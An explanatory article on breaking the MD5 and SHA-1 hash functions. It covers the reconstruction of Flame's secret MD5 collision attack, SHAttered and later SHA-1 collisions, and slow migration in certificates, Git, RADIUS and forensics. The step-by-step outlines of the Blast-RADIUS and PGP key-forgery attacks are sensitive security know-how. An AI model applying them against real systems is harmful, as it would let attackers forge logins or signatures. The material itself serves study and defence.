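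On 3 June 2012, Microsoft released an update that invalidated all past and present licensing authorities. Microsoft replaced them with new ones that could not sign code and traced back to a separate root that Windows did not trust. The new certificates had SHA-1 signatures, although cryptographers had published a theoretical break of SHA-1 seven years earlier.

### Detecting a collision from one file

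Microsoft first announced only that the attackers had exploited "an older cryptography algorithm". Marc Stevens, who had helped to develop the chosen-prefix attack on MD5, guessed that they had used a collision. Only the forged certificate was available, so he could not check by hashing both files and comparing the digests. But in 2008 he had written a prototype that could recognise a collision from one file alone. He used the name counter-cryptanalysis for the general approach of examining the input to a weak hash function for traces that an attack cannot avoid leaving.

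Stevens based the method on two regularities in the published attacks on MD5. Only a small number of differences between two blocks are known to make an attack feasible. And somewhere in the middle of the 64 steps, the two computations are either identical or differ by exactly 2^31 in each of the four state words, the pattern that den Boer and Bosselaers found in 1993. The program therefore tests each block of the file as follows:

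1. Hash the block as usual and save the state partway through, for example after step 44.
2. Guess how the other file's block and its state at that step differ from these, and apply the differences.
3. From that point, run MD5's steps forwards to the end of the block and backwards to its beginning. This is possible because every step is reversible for anyone who knows the block. The result is the state that the other file would have before and after the block.
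4. Compare the two states after the block. If they are equal, the block completes a collision.

The method needs only one of the two colliding files, because a correct guess of the differences in the middle of a block determines everything else about that block. If the file contains no collision, the calculated state is effectively random and each guess matches with a probability of about 2^-128, so a false alarm is practically impossible. Stevens listed 222 combinations of differences to try, so checking a file takes about 224 times as long as hashing it.

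A match also gives the state that the other file had before the block. The program can then check whether the preceding block is a near-collision block that leads to this state, and continue backwards until no guess fits. In the Flame certificate, it found four consecutive near-collision blocks in 0.03 seconds. This proved that the attackers had used a chosen-prefix collision. The program could not recover anything before those four blocks, so the serial number the attackers predicted remains unknown.

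Stevens also worked out a version for SHA-1, before anyone had found a SHA-1 collision. It tries 14 differences and takes about 15 times as long as ordinary hashing. Stevens proposed building these checks into software that verifies signatures, so that it could keep accepting old MD5 and SHA-1 signatures but reject forged ones. The method would not detect an attack based on a difference missing from the list or on an entirely new principle. Fillinger compares it to antivirus software that needs regular updates, and regards it as a temporary measure until people replace the hash function.

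### An unpublished attack on MD5

Stevens expected to find that Flame's makers had used HashClash, the program for computing chosen-prefix collisions that he had published in June 2009, but the differences between the blocks ruled this out. All four pairs of blocks had the same differences as Wang's 2004 collision, in message words w4, w11 and w14. The first and third pairs matched Wang's first pair, and the second and fourth matched Wang's second. The published chosen-prefix attacks used other differences, such as the 2007 attack, in which only w11 differed. Wang's attack could not have produced the certificates either, because it gives only identical-prefix collisions. Flame's makers had turned it into a chosen-prefix attack of their own.

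The attackers' way of constructing differential paths was also new to Stevens. In all four blocks, the two computations differed in every one of the 32 bits of the state word produced at step 6. No known method produced paths like that, and the pattern did not help in the search for colliding blocks. Stevens's explanation is that the attackers built the beginning and end of each path separately and joined them by an exhaustive search, which is more likely to succeed if every bit differs at the join. This was still less efficient than the published method. Fillinger estimated that it multiplied the number of combinations to try by about 2^13, or 8,000. The finished paths were also harder to satisfy. The first imposed 328 conditions on the state in the early steps, while a replacement that Stevens made with HashClash needed only 266.

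Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the attack from these four pairs of blocks. Like the published attacks, it began with a birthday search, which required fixed differences in a and d but let those in b and c vary. The first two blocks then removed the difference in c, apart from a constant, and let the difference in b change largely at random. The last two removed the remaining differences in b and c, including these random changes. Because the attackers did not have to control b in the first two blocks, they could find those blocks much faster.

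The certificate had room for only four near-collision blocks. Fillinger and Stevens compared the expected cost of several ways to find a collision:

| Method | MD5 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Flame's attack, with the settings that best fit the blocks | 2^49.3 |
| Flame's attack, with the most efficient settings | 2^46.6 |
| Published chosen-prefix attack, with four blocks | 2^44.55 |
| Brute force | 2^64.85 |

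Fillinger and Stevens's best estimate is that Flame's attack took about 27 times as much work as the published one, or roughly 40,000 hours on one processor core. At that rate, 560 cores could have produced a collision in three days. They considered this a large amount of computing, but not unreasonable even for a university research group. But the attackers would have had to repeat the computation because of the millisecond problem, and a hundred attempts would have kept 560 cores busy for ten months.

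The comparison may understate the attackers' efficiency. By the same estimate, the birthday search accounted for more than 99% of the work, and graphics processors run this kind of search very efficiently. A more selective birthday search would have made the blocks easier to find, so the attackers may have deliberately shifted work to it. All these figures depend on a reconstruction from a single collision.

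An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested an upper limit on the attackers' resources. If the attackers could have done 2^64.85 evaluations in a reasonable time, they could have found the collision by brute force and would not have needed a new attack. Brute force would have taken about 48,000 times as much computing as the attack they used.

### When the attackers developed it, and who they were

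The forged certificate is valid from 19 February 2010, and CWI, Stevens's institute, concluded that the attackers had apparently made the collision that month. The date is weak evidence because the attackers chose it, though they had little reason to choose one far in the future. Kaspersky found files that had been signed with the certificate on 28 December 2010, so the attackers had made the collision by then. It therefore probably dates from 2010, more than five years after Wang's team published theirs.

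Work on the attack probably started earlier. From June 2009, anyone could download HashClash and compute a chosen-prefix collision with less work than Flame's method required. Stevens argued that the attackers were unlikely to have developed a worse method after that, so they had probably begun between the publication of the first chosen-prefix attack in 2007 and the release of HashClash. This is plausible but not certain, because they might have wanted a program designed for their own hardware or had another reason to write their own.

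The blocks contain no information about who the attackers were. In June 2012 the cryptographer Matthew Green told Communications of the ACM that many organisations could have written the malware, but very few could have developed a new collision attack. Green thought a state with considerable resources was very likely behind it, but said that nobody knew which one. The malware analysts were also nearly certain that a state was responsible. On 19 June 2012 *The Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together. According to Harvard's summary of the story, the NSA, the CIA and Israel's military had built it to collect intelligence for sabotage against Iran's nuclear programme.

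Flame's collision is direct evidence that people outside the public research community had developed their own attack on a widely used hash function and kept it secret, but not that they were ahead of public research. When Stevens first examined the certificate in 2012, he said the design had required "world-class cryptanalysis". After the full reconstruction, Fillinger and Stevens still thought it had taken considerable expertise, but they found no sign of superior techniques, and several parts were worse than the published equivalents. They also saw no reason for the attackers to have held back better techniques. Counter-cryptanalysis was not publicly known at the time, so the attackers had no reason to expect anyone to reconstruct their method from the certificate. If they had worried about revealing what they knew, they could have used the publicly available HashClash instead.

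Flame's makers did not need the secret method, because any knowledgeable attacker could have used the public one against Microsoft's licensing service from June 2009. Fillinger and Stevens knew of no earlier case of researchers reconstructing a secret attack of this kind from its real-world use. They could reconstruct this one only because others had found Flame. By then, its makers had been signing files with the forged certificate for at least 17 months.

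## How SHA-1 was broken, from the 2005 attack to SHAttered and after

SHA-1, the usual replacement for MD5, has a longer digest but a similar design, and Wang's approach worked against both.

### The rotation that separates SHA-1 from SHA-0

The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed SHA-1, and NIST published it in April 1995 as a quick fix for a May 1993 function now called SHA-0. The two functions differ by a single rotation.

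Like MD5, both functions cut the file into blocks of sixteen 32-bit words, but they expand these into 80 words, one for each step. The first sixteen, w_0 to w_15, are the block itself, and each later word is

w_i = (w_(i−3) ⊕ w_(i−8) ⊕ w_(i−14) ⊕ w_(i−16)) <<< 1

where ⊕ is XOR. SHA-0 has the same formula without the "<<< 1". The running state is five words, a to e, and each step computes

new word = (a <<< 5) + F(b, c, d) + e + K + w_i

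K is a constant, and F changes every 20 steps. The new word becomes a, and the old a, b, c and d become b, c, d and e, with b rotated before it becomes c. The old e is discarded.

In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux attacked SHA-0 using what is called a local collision. The attacker flips one bit of w_i, which changes one bit of the word computed at that step. Over the next five steps that word passes through a, b, c, d and e, and at each step the attacker flips another bit of the expanded block to cancel its effect. The changed word then leaves the state, and the states of the two computations match again. This works only if the carries and F behave as the attacker needs, so each local collision lowers the chance of success.

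The attacker can't place local collisions freely. The first 16 words determine the other 64, so the pattern of starting points must also obey the expansion formula. SHA-0's formula has no rotation, so the fifth bit of each expanded word depends only on the fifth bits of earlier words, and likewise for every other position. The attacker can therefore start all the local collisions at one bit position. Sixteen bits then fix the whole pattern, and a computer can check all 65,535 possibilities and pick the best. In SHA-1, each use of the formula rotates the bits one place to the left, which mixes the positions and spreads the disturbances through the rounds. Leurent and Peyrin give this as the reason the early method broke SHA-0 but not SHA-1.

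The best published collision attack on SHA-0 takes about 2^33.6 hash evaluations, few enough for a decent smartphone. The best on SHA-1 takes about 2^61.2, roughly 200 million times as many. The difference comes from the rotation that SHA-1 adds to SHA-0, which takes a computer almost no extra work.

### From 2^80 to 2^61

The table lists the main results on collisions in SHA-1. Costs are in evaluations of the compression function.

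| Year | Attack | Cost | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Brute force | 2^80 | No |
| 2005 | Wang, Yin and Yu, full function | 2^69 | No |
| 2011 | 75 of the 80 steps | 2^57.7 | Yes |
| 2013 | Stevens, full function | 2^61 | No |
| 2015 | Compression function alone | 2^57.5 | Yes |
| 2017 | SHAttered, full function | 2^63.1 | Yes |
| 2020 | Improved identical-prefix attack | 2^61.2 | No |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix attack | 2^63.4 | Yes |

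In February 2005, Schneier reported in *SHA-1 Broken* (2005) that Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu were circulating a paper with an attack on the full SHA-1 function. He could not yet tell whether the attack was real, but he thought the paper looked good. He wrote that the attack more or less finished SHA-1 as a hash function for digital signatures.

Two obstacles had protected SHA-1 until then. Karpman (2017), in *Recent advances on SHA-1 collision attacks*, explains that an attacker who uses a single block needs all differences in the state to vanish by the last steps, and no pattern of local collisions achieves this with little enough computation. The second obstacle was that some of the corrections a local collision needs are impossible in the first 20 steps, where the function F selects between the bits of c and d.

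Wang and her colleagues got round both. They worked out by hand an irregular differential path for roughly the first 16 steps. Such a path could lead from almost any starting difference into the regular pattern of local collisions, so the attacker could choose whichever pattern needed the least computation over the remaining steps, even if it left a small difference at the end. A second block with the same differences, but with opposite signs, cancelled that remaining difference. Wang's MD5 attack had used two blocks in much the same way.

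As with MD5, most of the work of finding suitable blocks goes into the later steps. Attackers can reduce this work with neutral bits, which Eli Biham and Rafi Chen introduced in 2004 for SHA-0. These are bits of the block that the attacker can flip without violating any condition up to a certain step. Combinations of neutral bits are usually neutral too, so 20 of them can turn one partial solution into about a million.

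Nobody had the computing power for 2^69 evaluations, so researchers tested their methods on versions of SHA-1 with fewer steps. *Finding collisions for SHA-1* (Karpman, 2018) lists collisions for 58 steps in 2005, 64 in 2006, 70 in 2007, 73 in 2010 and 75 in 2011. Between 64 and 75 steps, the computation required rose from about 2^35 to 2^57.7, roughly fourfold per step. At that rate, the full 80 steps would have required about 2^68.

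Stevens's 2013 attack needed an estimated 2^61 evaluations, 256 times fewer than the 2005 estimate, because he had a better way of choosing and using the pattern of local collisions. Earlier researchers had judged a pattern by counting its local collisions, and later by counting the conditions on individual bits. But overlapping local collisions affect one another, and a carry that breaks one differential path may open another that works just as well. Stevens used a computer to go through every differential path compatible with a pattern and calculate the exact best probability of success.

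### The compression function in 2015

Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin next attacked the compression function alone, with a starting state they chose. Choosing the state makes the attack easier, because the attacker can fix the words in the middle of the computation and work outwards in both directions. In a real collision the starting state is given, and the attacker uses up their control on the first steps.

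In December 2014 they found such a collision for 76 steps after about four days of computation on a single graphics processor (GPU). A collision for all 80 steps took nearly 150 times as much computation, about 2^57.5 compared with 2^50.3, rather than the roughly 32 times they had first expected. It also required a new attack as well as more hardware. In September 2015, after ten days on a homemade cluster of 64 GPUs, they found a collision in the full compression function. Karpman estimated that the same computation would cost about $2,000 on Amazon's cheapest rented machines.

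This gave the team measurements from working code instead of a theoretical estimate, though it was not a collision in SHA-1. They projected that a real collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented GPU time. Karpman recalls an early estimate of about 50 times the work of the 2015 attack, or 2^63.1. He called the estimate possibly optimistic, but it was almost exactly right.

### SHAttered

A 64-GPU cluster was too small to find a SHA-1 collision, so Stevens and Karpman joined with researchers at Google, which had the machines. On 15 January 2017 they found the first publicly known collision, in an attack that became known as SHAttered.

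SHAttered gives an identical-prefix collision, in which two messages share their first 192 bytes and then differ in the next two 64-byte blocks. As in Wang's attacks, the second pair of blocks cancels the difference that the first pair leaves in the hash's internal state.

The team computed the first pair on ordinary processors in eight Google data centres. They split the work into jobs of about an hour so that a machine failure or a higher-priority user would waste little of it. They found a near-collision after 3,583 core-years, then spent another 2,987 core-years finding a second one to give themselves a little more freedom in designing the path for the next block. Together, the two searches account for the "6,500 CPU-years" usually quoted for the attack.

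The second pair of blocks was harder to find. The first search could stop at any of several equally good differences, but the second had to cancel one particular difference, starting from a state that was already fixed. Over the first five steps, only 15 bits of the state were free of conditions, and the block's words had to satisfy 23 equations of their own. The team's first differential paths had no solutions, which threatened the whole project, according to *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*. The team then translated the first eight steps into a large logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for values that make such a formula true. The solver produced a replacement for the beginning of the path.

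The search for the second pair ran on GPUs. A GPU has many more cores than an ordinary processor, but they work in groups of 32 that must execute the same instruction at the same time. If one candidate solution fails a test and another passes, part of the group sits idle. The program therefore sorted partial solutions by the step they had reached and processed each batch together. This phase took the equivalent of 71 to 114 years on a single GPU, depending on the model. The team was lucky, since the search takes about 2.5 times as long on average.

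Renting machines for the second pair would have cost about $560,000 at Amazon's normal price, or about $110,000 for a patient attacker who waited for cheap spare capacity. Neither figure includes the first pair.

### One collision, any number of PDFs

The team had to compute only one collision to make as many pairs of colliding PDFs as they liked. Both files start with the same 192-byte prefix, which is the beginning of a PDF that contains a JPEG image. The prefix includes a comment that reads "SHA-1 is dead!!!!!" and ends with the start of a second comment. A JPEG comment begins with its own length, stored in two bytes. For the second comment, the first length byte is the last byte of the prefix, and the second is the first byte of the colliding blocks. That second byte differs between the files, so the comment is 383 bytes long in one and 371 in the other.

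Image viewers skip the comment. It ends after the colliding blocks, in data that the two files share, but 12 bytes later in one file than in the other. The attacker can use those 12 bytes to start another comment that hides the first of two pictures. Both files contain both pictures, but one file shows the first and the other shows the second.

The pictures come after the collision in the file, so the attacker can replace them without further cryptanalysis. They can be scans of two different contracts, even ones several pages long. Karpman showed a pair of PDFs called calvin.pdf and hobbes.pdf with the same digest. But every such PDF starts with the same 320 bytes, apart from the differences between the two versions, so software can easily recognise it. Other kinds of file, such as ones designed to attack the version-control program Git, would need a new collision.

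### Why it took more than 2^61

Even with good luck, SHAttered needed the equivalent of 2^63.1 SHA-1 evaluations, over four times Stevens's estimate. The team's prototype was expected to need 2^64.7, about 13 times the estimate.

Part of the gap comes from how cryptographers measure the work an attack takes. They time the attack on a machine and divide by the time that machine needs for one SHA-1 evaluation. GPUs are much better at plain hashing than at a search with many branches, so the same attack counts as more evaluations on a GPU even when it finishes much sooner. Karpman gives the example of the 76-step attack, which took the equivalent of 2^49.1 evaluations on an ordinary processor and 2^50.3 on a GPU, but 606 core-days on the processor and only 4.4 days on the GPU. Stevens's estimate did not account for the GPU's lower efficiency at this kind of search.

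It also left out the work wasted when machines failed or other jobs interrupted the computation, which was spread over several data centres. The second block was more complicated than the literature had suggested. The extra near-collision for the first block added about 2^59.75 evaluations. The team cautioned against taking their total too literally, because the same attack could have taken anywhere from 2^62.3 to 2^65.1 evaluations, depending on luck and equipment.

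The SHAttered team described their attack as more than 100,000 times faster than brute force, which is correct if both run on the same kind of machine. But brute force is simple enough to run on purpose-built chips. Karpman estimated that finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force within a year would take either 12.6 million GPUs, drawing 3.1 gigawatts, or about 2,900 machines as fast as those that mine Bitcoin, drawing 4 megawatts. He thought an attack run entirely on GPUs was only about 100 times more energy-efficient than brute force on such chips. If he is right, a 160-bit digest no longer protects against collisions found by a state or a large company, even if the hash function has no flaw.

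### The first chosen-prefix collision

In 2013 the best chosen-prefix attack on SHA-1 took about 2^77 evaluations, not much better than brute force. The attack began with a birthday search for a pair of states whose difference a single near-collision block could remove, and Stevens knew only 192 such differences. Gaëtan Leurent and Peyrin found many more, and in 2019 they showed how to remove a difference in several stages. They carried out an improved version of their attack that summer and published it in January 2020.

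Their method uses a graph in which each node is a difference between the two states, and an edge leads from one node to another if a single near-collision block can turn the first difference into the second. The goal is to reach zero. They computed a graph of about 2^36 differences from which at most ten blocks lead to zero, and it took up two terabytes. During the attack they also looked one block beyond the graph, which in effect enlarged it to about 2^38 differences. A larger graph lets the birthday search reach one of its differences sooner.

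While searching for a block, they also accepted any result that brought the difference closer to zero, rather than committing to one route. Because so many results were acceptable, they expected all the earlier blocks together to take only about as much computation as the last one, which has to produce one exact difference.

Leurent and Peyrin also sped up the search for each block. They found additional groups of bits they could flip without spoiling a partial solution, and they tested conditions earlier, so the program abandoned hopeless candidates sooner. This reduced the computation needed for an identical-prefix collision from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 on the same model of GPU. A chosen-prefix collision took 2^63.4, only four or five times as much, whereas for MD5 it takes about eight million times as much as an identical-prefix collision.

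Leurent and Peyrin rented 900 gaming GPUs in 150 ordinary PCs for two months. They first estimated that cloud companies such as Amazon and Google would charge about $160,000, but they paid $75,600 to a smaller firm that rented out gaming hardware. The birthday search started on 27 July 2019 and took 34 days. They were unlucky and needed more than twice the expected number of partial matches. They then found the nine pairs of blocks between 7 and 27 September, in less than half the expected computing time. The GPUs often stood idle while they prepared the path for the next block by hand. They estimated that, without the delays and at the lower rental prices of early 2020, a chosen-prefix collision would cost $45,000 and an identical-prefix collision $11,000.

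### Impersonating a PGP user

Leurent and Peyrin used their collision against PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email and files. PGP users can vouch for each other by signing one another's certificates. The older branch of GnuPG, a free version of PGP, still used SHA-1 for these signatures by default.

The attacker, Bob, wants a signed key in the name of Alice. He makes two keys:

- Key A is 8,192 bits long and carries Alice's name.
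- Key B is 6,144 bits long and carries Bob's own name and a small JPEG picture.

The signed data consist of the key, then the name or picture, then details that the signer adds, such as the date. Key B is 256 bytes shorter than key A, so its picture begins before the point where key A ends. Bob puts the colliding blocks inside both keys and makes everything after them identical. In key A, the bytes of the picture are part of a long random-looking number. In key B, the bytes that form the end of key A and Alice's name come after the picture, where image viewers ignore them. Bob asks somebody to sign key B with its picture and copies the signature to key A, which lets him sign messages as Alice.

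Unlike the forgers of the 2008 and Flame certificates, Bob doesn't have to predict a serial number or dates, because a PGP signer's entries come at the end, in the part that the two files share. The victim's name also comes after the collision, so Bob can reuse the collision to impersonate anyone else with almost no extra computation. To prevent misuse, Leurent and Peyrin gave their example keys a date far in the future.

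Leurent and Peyrin also estimated that finding two files that match under both MD5 and SHA-1 would cost about $720,000. Some older internet protocols hashed the same data with both functions and joined the digests, but Joux had shown in 2004 that this adds little security. An attacker finds 64 SHA-1 collisions one after another, each starting from the state the previous one left. At each of the 64 places, either version of the block gives the same state, so the attacker has 2^64 different files with the same SHA-1 digest. By the birthday bound, two of these are likely to have the same MD5 digest as well. Nobody appears to have carried out the whole computation.

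### The 2012 cost forecast

In October 2012, Schneier (2012), in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published a forecast by Jesse Walker, a researcher at Intel. Walker started from an attack of 2^60 evaluations and allowed 2^14 processor cycles for each, or 2^74 cycles in all. A server with 32 cores delivered about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack would take 2^13 server-years. At Amazon's price of about $350 per server-year, that came to $2.77 million. Walker then assumed that servers would double in speed every 18 months while the rent stayed the same:

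| Year | Forecast cost of a collision |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million |
| 2015 | $700,000 |
| 2018 | $173,000 |
| 2021 | $43,000 |

He concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018, and that a university research project could by 2021. MIT Technology Review's *Faster Computation Will Damage the Internet’s Integrity* (2012) reported the forecast to a wider public and said the good news was that ample time remained.

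Walker's figures imply a cost of about $280,000 in early 2017. SHAttered's second block would have cost between $110,000 and $560,000 to rent, so the forecast was close, but partly by luck, because his errors nearly cancelled out. Walker assumed that a SHA-1 evaluation took 2^14 cycles. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that it took nearer 2^8, and the SHAttered team's measurements imply about 220, so Walker's figure was some 70 times too high. But the real attack took almost nine times as many evaluations as he assumed, and another reader thought that the servers Amazon rented at that price were about ten times weaker than the one in his calculation. Together these two errors made the forecast about 90 times too low. Walker also left out GPUs, though he warned that they would make a collision cheaper.

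Walker's forecast implied that an identical-prefix collision would cost about $70,000 in 2020, but Leurent and Peyrin put the cost at $11,000. Most of the difference came from their improvements to the attack, which made it about nine times faster on the same GPU. Walker had projected the price of computing, but he acknowledged that he could not project improvements to the attack. His date for when academics could afford a collision was also too late, since two of them paid for a chosen-prefix collision, the harder kind, in 2019.

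Leurent and Peyrin forecast that a chosen-prefix collision would cost less than $10,000 by 2025. They also estimated that in 2010, when SHA-1 was still the most widely used hash function, a cluster of PlayStation 3 consoles could have run the attack for a few million dollars. The obstacle was that nobody had published the method. Flame's makers were using their own secret attack on MD5 that year, so somebody may have had an unpublished attack on SHA-1 too, but there is no evidence of one.

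Nobody appears to have published a cheaper attack on full SHA-1 since 2020, but attackers with more money could be much faster. *On the Cost of ASIC Hardware Crackers*, a 2021 study by Leurent, Peyrin and four others, estimates that a cluster of purpose-built chips costing a few million dollars could produce a chosen-prefix collision in a day or less.

None of these attacks produces second preimages. To find a different file with the same SHA-1 digest as a 140-gigabyte file of AI weights, Kelsey and Schneier's method would still need about 2^129 evaluations, which would take more than 20 trillion years at 10^18 evaluations per second.

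## How long MD5 and SHA-1 stayed in use after they were broken

The major web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in the first half of 2017, within months of SHAttered. Git, the program most software developers use to manage their code, still uses SHA-1 by default, and some networks still rely on MD5 to protect logins.

### Web certificates

Certificate authorities stopped signing website certificates with MD5 in January 2009, more than four years after Wang's collisions, although Microsoft's licensing service kept signing with it. Browsers accepted existing MD5 certificates for several more years, which left their users exposed to any forgery made while some authority was still using MD5. Mozilla announced that it would reject MD5 certificates after 30 June 2011, but Firefox accepted them until version 16, released in October 2012. Microsoft offered a Windows update that blocked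 them in August 2013 and began installing it automatically in February 2014.

Browser makers set dates in advance for ending the use of SHA-1. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that certificate authorities would have to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by 1 January 2016. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted the same date in 2014. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public certificate authorities in late January 2017, Firefox finished doing so on 24 February, and Microsoft's browsers followed on 9 May.

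Certificate authorities issued SHA-1 certificates for almost 11 years after the theoretical break, but stopped a year before anyone published a collision for the full hash function. In 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, proposed letting them issue SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016. It withdrew the proposal after Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin published a collision in SHA-1's compression function.

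### NIST's deadlines

NIST has moved its deadline for SHA-1 more than once. In March 2006 it told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010. In January 2011 it gave them until the end of 2013. After that, agencies could still use SHA-1 where collisions do no harm, such as in deriving keys or checking old signatures.

In December 2022 NIST announced that it would retire SHA-1 altogether by 31 December 2030. After that date the federal government may not buy cryptographic products that still use it. NIST also plans to delete SHA-1 from the standard that defines it. In October 2024 NIST published draft transition rules that kept the 2030 date and would also retire the 224-bit versions of SHA-2 and SHA-3. If NIST keeps that date, SHA-1 will have stayed in use for nearly 26 years after its theoretical break and nearly 14 after its practical one.

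### Blast-RADIUS

RADIUS is a protocol from 1991 that routers, VPN servers and other network equipment use to ask a central server whether to let a user in. The equipment sends a request that includes a fresh 16-byte random number. The server replies with an acceptance or a rejection and attaches a digest to prove that the reply is genuine:

MD5(header ‖ random number ‖ extra fields ‖ secret)

The header contains the code for "accept" or "reject", and the secret is a password that the two machines share.

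In July 2024 Sharon Goldberg, Marc Stevens and five colleagues published an attack called Blast-RADIUS, which turns a rejection into an acceptance. The attacker must be able to intercept traffic between the two machines, but doesn't need to know the secret or any user's password:

1. Try to log in with a wrong password, intercept the resulting request and read the random number.
2. Predict the server's rejection, and compute a chosen-prefix collision between it and a forged acceptance.
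3. Put the colliding bytes for the rejection into the request, in a field called Proxy-State, which the server has to copy unchanged into its reply.
4. Intercept the rejection, replace it with the forged acceptance and keep the server's digest.

The digest is valid for both replies because the secret comes after the colliding bytes. The secret is the shared ending S of an ordinary chosen-prefix collision, so the attacker does not need to know it.

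The random number changes with every request, so the attacker has to compute the collision while the equipment waits for a reply. Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 had typically taken hours, and the team reduced this to three to six minutes. Network equipment often times out after 30 to 60 seconds, so their demonstration was too slow for many real configurations. They expected graphics processors or purpose-built chips to make the computation tens or hundreds of times faster.

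When the team announced the attack, makers of RADIUS software and equipment released updates that let both machines require an additional field, the Message-Authenticator, on every request and reply. This field also uses MD5, but in a construction called HMAC, which hashes the secret before the message as well as after it. An attacker who doesn't know the secret therefore doesn't know the state from which the collision would have to start. RADIUS had included the field since 2000, but it was optional for most kinds of login. Company Wi-Fi networks generally use a kind of login that already required it, so the attack did not work on those logins. Sending RADIUS traffic through an encrypted TLS connection is a more thorough remedy, but many older devices can't do this.

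### Git

Git keeps every version of every file in a project and names each version by its SHA-1 digest. It stores directories as lists of these names, and each commit, a saved version of the project, contains the digests of its top directory and of the commit before it. The digest of the latest commit therefore covers everything before it, potentially millions of files (Chacon, 2026, *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*). A developer who signs one commit vouches for the whole history up to that point.

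An attacker with two colliding files could get the harmless one accepted into a Git project, wait for somebody to sign a commit, and then hand out copies of the project containing the other file. Every digest and signature would still match. The two SHAttered PDFs don't work for this, because Git adds a short header to each file before hashing it, which makes their digests differ.

Git's developers responded to SHAttered by adopting a hardened version of SHA-1 in Git 2.13.0, released in May 2017. This version uses a faster form of Stevens's method for detecting a collision from a single file, and Git refuses any file in which it finds traces of a known attack. All other files keep the same digests, so nobody had to convert existing repositories.

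Replacing SHA-1 has taken much longer. *Git and SHA-256* (2020) summarises the transition plan, which has four modes. In the first, Git stores data under SHA-256 but still accepts and displays SHA-1 names. The next two gradually let users work with SHA-256 names, and the last uses only SHA-256. The developers finished the last mode first, and anyone has been able to create a SHA-256-only project since version 2.29, in October 2020.

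The unfinished part is the translation between old and new names. Even a fairly small project can have hundreds or thousands of copies on different people's computers (Corbet, 2025, *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*). Their owners will not all convert on the same day, so Git has to be able to move commits between converted and unconverted copies. One developer, brian m. carlson, has done almost all the SHA-256 work. In October 2025 carlson estimated that the translation needed 200 to 400 patches, about 100 of which were done, and called the original schedule unrealistic without more contributors.

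Git 3.0 will make SHA-256 the default for new projects. It had not come out by the beginning of December 2026, but Nesbitt's *This Week in Source Control* (2026) reported a preview of version 2.98, which its release notes describe as the "antepenultimate release before Git 3.0". Git hosting sites are less ready. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon* surveyed them in September 2026 and found that Forgejo fully supported SHA-256, GitLab had experimental support, and GitHub and Bitbucket had none. Existing projects can stay on SHA-1 indefinitely, since Git's documentation gives no plan to deprecate the old format.

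Chacon, who works on a Git-based product called GitButler, thinks the disadvantages of the new default will far outweigh its benefits. An attacker has to win a project's trust before a collision is useful, and Chacon notes that nobody has demonstrated a practical way to exploit one against Git. The hardened SHA-1 strengthens this argument because it should catch files made with any of the published attacks. But many projects accept files from strangers, so they need collision resistance, and SHA-1 now provides it only against attacks that the detector recognises. The documentation gives this and the falling cost of hardware as reasons for changing. Flame's makers had a secret attack on MD5, although Stevens's program could still detect it.

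### Digital forensics

Investigators use digests to show that evidence has not changed and to search seized disks for known files. In a position approved in September 2019, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which publishes guidance for forensic examiners, recommended moving to SHA-2 and SHA-3 but held that MD5 and SHA-1 remain acceptable for both purposes. It reasoned that the known attacks can create two files with the same digest but cannot create a file that matches the digest of an existing one. However, it accepts only SHA-2 and SHA-3 when a match would serve as evidence without anyone looking at the file.

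In *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018*, Schneier (2018) called the draft "technically correct" but thought it "really bad form" to accept the two functions for any purpose. He wanted the group to press software vendors to replace them.

Whether SWGDE's reasoning holds depends on who made the file. Once an examiner has recorded the MD5 digest of a suspect's spreadsheet, nobody else can alter the file undetected, but the suspect could already have prepared a second version with the same digest. SWGDE acknowledges that hashing does not protect against manipulation before the digest is recorded and relies on careful collection to prevent it, but careful collection would not reveal that a genuine file from the suspect's disk has a second version with the same digest.

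Searching for known illegal files by hash is similar. Nobody can make a harmless file match an illegal one that somebody else created. But whoever creates an illegal file could also make a harmless file with the same hash and circulate it, so that innocent people's disks produce matches. Looking at a matched file shows whether it is illegal, and SWGDE's exception covers cases where nobody looks.

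The argument is weakest when investigators use digests to decide which files to ignore. NIST publishes a list of digests of known software for this purpose. A reader of Schneier's blog described how an attacker could write a harmless game and a malicious program with the same MD5 digest and get the game listed, so that investigators would skip the malicious program. This requires only a collision, which takes little computation to find for MD5. The developer of a tool for searching NIST's list wrote in the same discussion that they had dropped support for SHA-1 and SHA-256 because more than 99.9% of queries had used MD5.

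### Why replacement takes so long

Old devices caused much of the delay. In December 2015 the internet company Cloudflare estimated that more than 37 million people were using browsers that did not support SHA-256 certificates. Weeks after the ban on new SHA-1 certificates took effect, Mozilla agreed to let Symantec issue a few more to the payment company Worldpay, because thousands of its card terminals accepted only SHA-1.

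Many file formats and protocols also have no room for a different hash function. A certificate names the algorithm its signer used, so authorities could switch to SHA-256 without redesigning certificates. But a RADIUS reply has exactly 16 bytes for the digest, the length of an MD5 digest, and no field to identify the hash function. Git has a similar problem because its SHA-1 names are 40 characters long, its SHA-256 names are 64, and other programs have copied the shorter names into their own records. Taylor Blau (2025), a Git developer, warned that hosting sites may have to rebuild large databases whose columns hold 40-character names. Older versions of Git cannot open a SHA-256 project and stop with an error.

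Another of Schneier's readers had spent 15 years running a system that recorded the MD5 digests of files passing through it. Most of the files were later deleted, so they could not be hashed again, and the system had to keep supporting MD5.

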